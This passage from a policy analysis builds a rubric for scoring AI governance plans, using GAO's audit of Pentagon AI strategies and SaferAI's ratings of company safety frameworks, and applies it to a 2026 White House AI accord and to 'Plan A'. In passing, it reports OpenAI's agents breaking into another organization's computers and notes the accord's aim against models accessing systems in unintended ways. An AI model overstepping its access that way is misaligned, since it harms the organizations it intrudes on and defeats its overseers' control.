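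Another difficulty is that parties most often keep the promises that require the least of them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested that countries often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. The same may be true of companies that report their models' capabilities. Even the Montreal Protocol became much easier to keep once industry had substitutes to sell. Anthropic kept its pledge while the safeguards were affordable and dropped it before they became prohibitively expensive.

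An author can still guard against the ways these plans failed with little effort. In the invented plan, the institute could tighten a threshold immediately, but anyone who wanted to loosen one would have to publish the reasons, wait 90 days and get the agreement of a body that the company doesn't control. If the plan had an end date, its limits would stay in force after that date until the parties agreed on new ones. The ministry would put the institute's staff, budget and right of access into a statute while the government that wanted the plan was still in office.

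## Scoring a plan, with a worked assessment

A *rubric* is a fixed list of criteria with a description of what earns each score, so that different people can judge different plans in the same way. It can give a minister choosing between two drafts of a plan a quicker comparison than long notes on each. Auditors have used one to assess military AI strategies, and researchers have used one to assess company safety frameworks.

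### How GAO rated the Pentagon's strategies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) rates nine of the Defense Department's AI-related strategies and plans, including those of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The auditors looked for ten characteristics, seven from GAO's earlier work on what a comprehensive strategy should contain and three (ethical values, workforce and risk) from federal standards for internal control.

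| Characteristic | What the auditors looked for | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The main purpose | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and method | The issues, what the strategy covers and how the department developed it | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Goals and objectives | The overall results wanted | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Steps towards those results and ways to gauge progress | 1 | 8 | 0 |
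| Resources and investments | Costs, and the people, skills and technology needed | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Roles and coordination | Who manages and oversees the work, and how they coordinate | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| External factors | Outside conditions that could prevent success | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ethical values | A commitment to integrity and ethics | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce | A commitment to recruit, develop and keep competent people | 8 | 1 | 0 |
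| Risk | Risks to the objectives, and responses to them | 0 | 4 | 5 |

All nine documents fully stated their goals, but only one fully set out its activities, milestones and measures, and none fully described its resources. The department's main AI strategy from 2018, which GAO rated separately, fully included four of the characteristics and partly included the other six. It too discussed resources only in general terms.

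Officials had explanations for the gaps. An Army official told the auditors that performance measures usually appear in the order that carries out a strategy. Another pointed to committees that set budgets and track progress. The Marine Corps and the Navy considered their AI work too new for some of the details. These explanations are partly fair, since something missing from a strategy may exist in another document. An assessor should ask to see that document before scoring the item zero. A Navy official also admitted that the Navy had never carried out some of the actions in its plan, which nobody could have learned from the plan alone.

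GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed six as implemented, using a fairly generous standard. One called for guidance telling the department's components to include all ten characteristics in future strategies. The department instead published a new strategy in 2023 that used four principles from another GAO framework, and later issued instructions for carrying it out. GAO accepted this as meeting the intent. Another called for a roadmap for a shared AI development platform. The department eventually dropped the platform in favour of other tools, and GAO closed that recommendation too. Rating the 2023 strategy against the same ten characteristics would give better evidence of improvement than the number of closed recommendations.

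The open recommendation concerns the roles of organizations that work together on AI. As of August 2025, more than three years after the audit, the department had not published the directive it had promised on these roles. Yet seven of the nine documents had fully met the criterion for roles. Each organization can describe its own part clearly while nobody settles who does what when they work together. A staged plan is especially prone to this problem because work passes from one body to another at every gate.

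### How SaferAI rated company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies a much longer list to twelve companies' frameworks. Its researchers, from the organization SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- *Risk identification:* finding known and unknown dangers and working out how they could lead to harm.
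- *Risk analysis and evaluation:* deciding how much risk is acceptable and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
- *Risk treatment:* choosing safeguards and checking that they work.
- *Risk governance:* settling who decides, who checks the decision and what the company publishes.

Within each area, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it.

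| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. The strongest existing practice is in governance, but few companies have adopted it. The weakest is in risk analysis. No company scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%.

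These scores compare the frameworks with industries that have decades of experience, so 18% is less damning than it may seem. The 54% is more useful because it shows that companies could improve a lot by copying commitments their competitors have already made.

The ratings cover whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. They also don't show whether companies keep their commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a document reporting its evaluations, although it had promised to share such results. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but it would have been better for an outsider to rate that framework.

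The choice of what to rate can change the ranking. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both results can be right, because SaferAI rates what companies promise in their frameworks and AI Lab Watch also considers their wider conduct.

### A rubric with five criteria

SaferAI's researchers wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores, which is too much for an official with a week to assess a plan. The shorter rubric below covers five things a staged plan needs. A plan that falls between two descriptions gets a 1 or a 3.

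| Criterion | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Names no particular harm | Names the harms, but not what would show that the plan had failed | States inputs, outputs and outcomes, the evidence that each is unmet, and the main assumptions |
| Stages and dates | No order, dates or conditions | Dates or conditions for some steps, but no response if a party misses one | A date or measurable condition for every step, and a stated response if a party misses it |
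| Owners | Leaves tasks to "stakeholders" | An owner for each main task, but nobody independent with power to stop or punish | One owner for every task, and an independent body with power to stop or punish |
| Capacity | No account of staff, money, access, legal power or time | States what the owners need, but part of it does not exist yet | Evidence that every owner has all of it |
| Learning from failure | No duty to find or report failures | Reports to an outside body, but no independent investigation | Deadlines for finding and reporting failures, an independent investigation, publication, and a check that the changes work |

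Raters should quote the passage that supports each score, as SaferAI's researchers did, so that others can check the score. They should also date their scores, because parties often add to a plan after they announce it. If the parties state only that they "aim" to take a step, raters should treat that step as a gap until the parties take it.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose the ministry in the invented plan has made every improvement suggested so far except one: it never asked for money to pay the institute's testers, and the plan doesn't mention their staffing or access. The plan might score 4 for its objective, 4 for stages, 4 for owners, 0 for capacity and 3 for learning from failure. The total of 15, an average of 3 out of 4, makes the plan look good even though nobody will carry out the tests its first gate depends on.

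In an average, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. This is sometimes reasonable, but a clear objective can't make up for a lack of money to pay testers. Averaging also encourages the easiest improvements. An author can rewrite an objective in an afternoon, while paying for ten teams of testers may need a vote in parliament, yet one extra point for either raises the average by the same amount.

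Both existing ratings show that an overall score can hide weaknesses in individual areas. If "fully" counts as one point and "partly" as half, the Pentagon's nine documents get 62% of the available points, even though none of them fully described its resources. In SaferAI's ratings, xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but xAI scores 5% on risk treatment and NVIDIA 14%.

The alternative is to set a minimum for each criterion. If the minimum is 2, the ministry's plan fails, and anyone can see why. But a minimum throws away information, since a plan with four 4s and a 1 fails just as a plan with five 1s does. It is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a plan deserves to pass, but on each criterion a rater has a 10% chance of wrongly scoring it below the minimum. If the mistakes are independent, the plan has about a 41% chance of failing (1 − 0.9⁵). A one-point mistake on one criterion changes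 the average by only 0.2.

A geometric mean is a possible compromise. The rater multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. But if the ministry's plan had a 1 for capacity, its geometric mean would be about 2.9, not much below its ordinary average of 3.2. The method therefore detects a complete lack of capacity but not a severe shortage.

It is better to publish all five scores, apply the minimum to each, and use the average only to rank the plans that pass. A second rater should check any score that would make a plan fail. The right minimum depends on the decision. A 2 for capacity may be enough to start negotiating over a proposal, because the proposal at least identifies what it needs. It is not enough when a dangerous model is up for approval at a gate and the institute has no testers.

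### How to test whether raters agree

Two raters should score the same plans separately before they discuss them. At GAO, two analysts rated each document, and a third settled the differences without knowing who the two analysts were. SaferAI instead had one researcher score each area and two others review the results. SaferAI's method takes less work, but reviewers who have already seen a score may be influenced by it, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the criteria are clear.

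The simplest measure is the share of scores on which the raters agree, but they would agree on some by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, the two raters agreed on 76% of their yes-or-no scores. If each said yes 53% of the time, the average in the final results, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). Kappa would then be about 0.52, or moderate agreement. If both had said yes 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 76% would give a kappa of only 0.25.

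On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 matters less than one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa accounts for this, for example by squaring the gap, so that a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. One plan provides only five pairs of scores, too few for a useful result, while ten plans provide fifty. The raters should also check their agreement on each criterion separately, since they may agree perfectly on objectives and hardly at all on capacity.

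When two raters disagree, they can compare the passages they copied out. If one missed a sentence, pointing it out settles the disagreement. If they read the same sentence differently, the description in the rubric probably needs rewriting, and they should test the new wording on plans they haven't scored before. Agreement doesn't prove they are right, though. Two people who used to work for AI companies might both overrate an auditor's independence, so it helps to choose raters with different backgrounds.

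### What the White House accord contains

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

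The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
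2. *An internal team.* The team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator.* This outsider also assesses whether the controls are working.
4. *An independent committee of the board.* The committee receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The text adds that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

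The accord is voluntary. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that companies only "should" implement the four layers. But the accord ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", so a signatory that did nothing could not easily claim that the accord was only advice.

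CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates.

| Date | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and prevent unexpected access to technical systems | Agreed |
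| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim" |

The third step may let each company write its own standards, since the White House describes it as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) describes it as "minimum standards for AI oversight", which is easy to misread as a single set of rules for the whole industry.

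### The accord's scores

The accord scores 2 for its *objective*. It names several dangers, and one is specific enough to tell when a company has failed to achieve the aim, which is when its model breaks into another organization's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. For biological and chemical threats, the accord gives only a general aim that the technology "behaves as intended" and sets no level of risk that would count as failure. That aim also doesn't cover a model that does exactly what its developer intended but might still help an attacker.

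In September, the accord would have scored 0 for *stages and dates*. The December deadlines raise this to 2. The companies have not said how they will respond to a missed deadline, the announced dates stop at the end of January, and no step depends on what a model can do. The order is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they will examine. Auditors that arrive early could help write those standards, but would then be checking their own advice. The board committee's review is due on the same day as the standards, so the committee may have little to review.

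The division of work between *owners* is the accord's best feature, though it still scores only 2. Banks and public companies have long used a similar arrangement, in which management runs the controls, internal and outside testers check them, and the board oversees the results. A second rater might reasonably give it a 3, but nobody outside the company can stop a release or punish a broken promise. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but it doesn't have to hold back a model in the meantime. The accord sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, so a company can choose a lenient one. The White House's December list names SpaceX in place of xAI, so an assessor should also ask which company's board will supply the committee.

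*Capacity* scores 1. The companies can afford the work and have promised that a team and an auditor will exist, but the auditors may not be able to do their job. The accord doesn't specify which versions of a model they may examine, for how long or with how many staff. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it doesn't specify a common testing method either, so six auditors could each test something different and produce results that nobody can compare.

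The companies also have only 28 days from the December meeting to hire auditors, and few firms are qualified. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to these reviews. Many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, so a company that wants to please the White House may avoid them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators before the accord, so they might meet the deadline with arrangements they were making anyway. Those audits could be good, but they would be little evidence that the accord had changed anything.

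The accord also scores 1 for *learning from failure*. Companies must identify and fix problems promptly, and directors must hear about them. That could help, because OpenAI's early warnings in May did not reach the leaders who needed them in July. But companies don't have to tell victims, the government or other companies about a failure, and they can keep their audit reports secret. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, but people would have much better grounds for confidence if they could read the audits.

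The average is 1.6, up from 1.2 in September. If the minimum is 2, the accord fails on capacity and on learning from failure. The following evidence would change its scores:

| Criterion | Score | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 2 | A published list of results that count as failure | Standards that leave out the dangers named in the text |
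| Stages and dates | 2 | Later deadlines, with a response if a company misses one | The White House drops the current deadlines |
| Owners | 2 | A written power for an independent body to delay a release | Companies leave the audits to their own staff |
| Capacity | 1 | Contracts that give auditors enough staff, time and access to named models | Companies still have no auditors after the deadline |
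| Learning from failure | 1 | A duty to tell victims and an outside body about incidents | Companies withhold known failures from their boards |

The public may never know whether the companies met their deadlines, because the process for internal controls is the only step they have agreed to announce. An assessor could write to all six companies in the first week of January to ask who the auditor is, when its contract began and which models it may examine. A refusal to answer would not prove that a company had missed the deadline, but it would be a good reason to leave the capacity score at 1.

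One objection is that the rubric is unfair to a one-page document. National Law Review reasonably argues that a general requirement for effective controls and independent tests may age better than detailed technical rules. But the rubric doesn't require technical rules. Two more sentences would be enough to give an auditor the right to see a model and to set out the response to a missed deadline, and neither would go out of date when the next model arrived.

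### Plan A for contrast

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario in which the United States and China jointly supervise AI development, scores higher on every criterion.

| Criterion | Accord | Plan A | Reason for Plan A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 2 | 3 | Clear aims and stated assumptions, but no test of whether alignment is solved |
| Stages and dates | 2 | 3 | Ordered steps and rules for withdrawal, but no measurable condition for the last gate |
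| Owners | 2 | 3 | Each government regulates its own companies and others verify, but future negotiators must set the ceiling |
| Capacity | 1 | 2 | Estimates of costs and preparation time, but no inspectors or legal powers yet |
| Learning from failure | 1 | 2 | Published research could expose failures, but nobody could make both governments act on them |
| Average | 1.6 | 2.6 | |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | |

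Plan A meets a minimum score of 2, but it earned its capacity score only by describing what it would need. If the two governments signed it tomorrow, they could not begin the inspections, so anyone deciding whether to rely on it should require a higher score. Plan A also benefits from its length, because it has room to explain things that a one-page accord leaves out.

### Quality and the chance of adoption

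The accord has the lower scores, but six companies have signed it. The AI Futures Project gives its own Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of adoption. Multiplying each plan's average score by its chance of adoption doesn't give a meaningful comparison. With a 10% chance, Plan A would get 0.26 and the accord 1.6, but that wouldn't make the accord six times as good. A score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much safety as a score of 2, and the two plans address different problems. The accord won't restrain a Chinese developer, even if the six companies keep every promise in it.

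An assessor should therefore report the quality of the document separately from the chance that the parties adopt it and the chance that they then do what it requires. The parties have already signed the accord, so only their compliance is still in doubt. Past behaviour is moderately encouraging, since five of the six companies met the Seoul deadline with a safety framework or at least a draft. Most of them will probably be able to name an internal team and an auditor by early January. There is much less reason to expect thorough audits, because many of the documents written for the Seoul deadline were vague.

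Adopting a weak plan can also make a stronger one more or less likely. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, and Eastland reports that it is meant to sidestep new government rules. She also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. If the accord satisfies those voters, Congress will have less reason to act. But the accord also commits an administration that had been wary of outside evaluators to the principle of independent audits, and its text allows for a later law. A better measure of its effect than the number of companies that signed will be whether members of Congress cite it in 2027 as a first draft of that law or as a reason not to write one.
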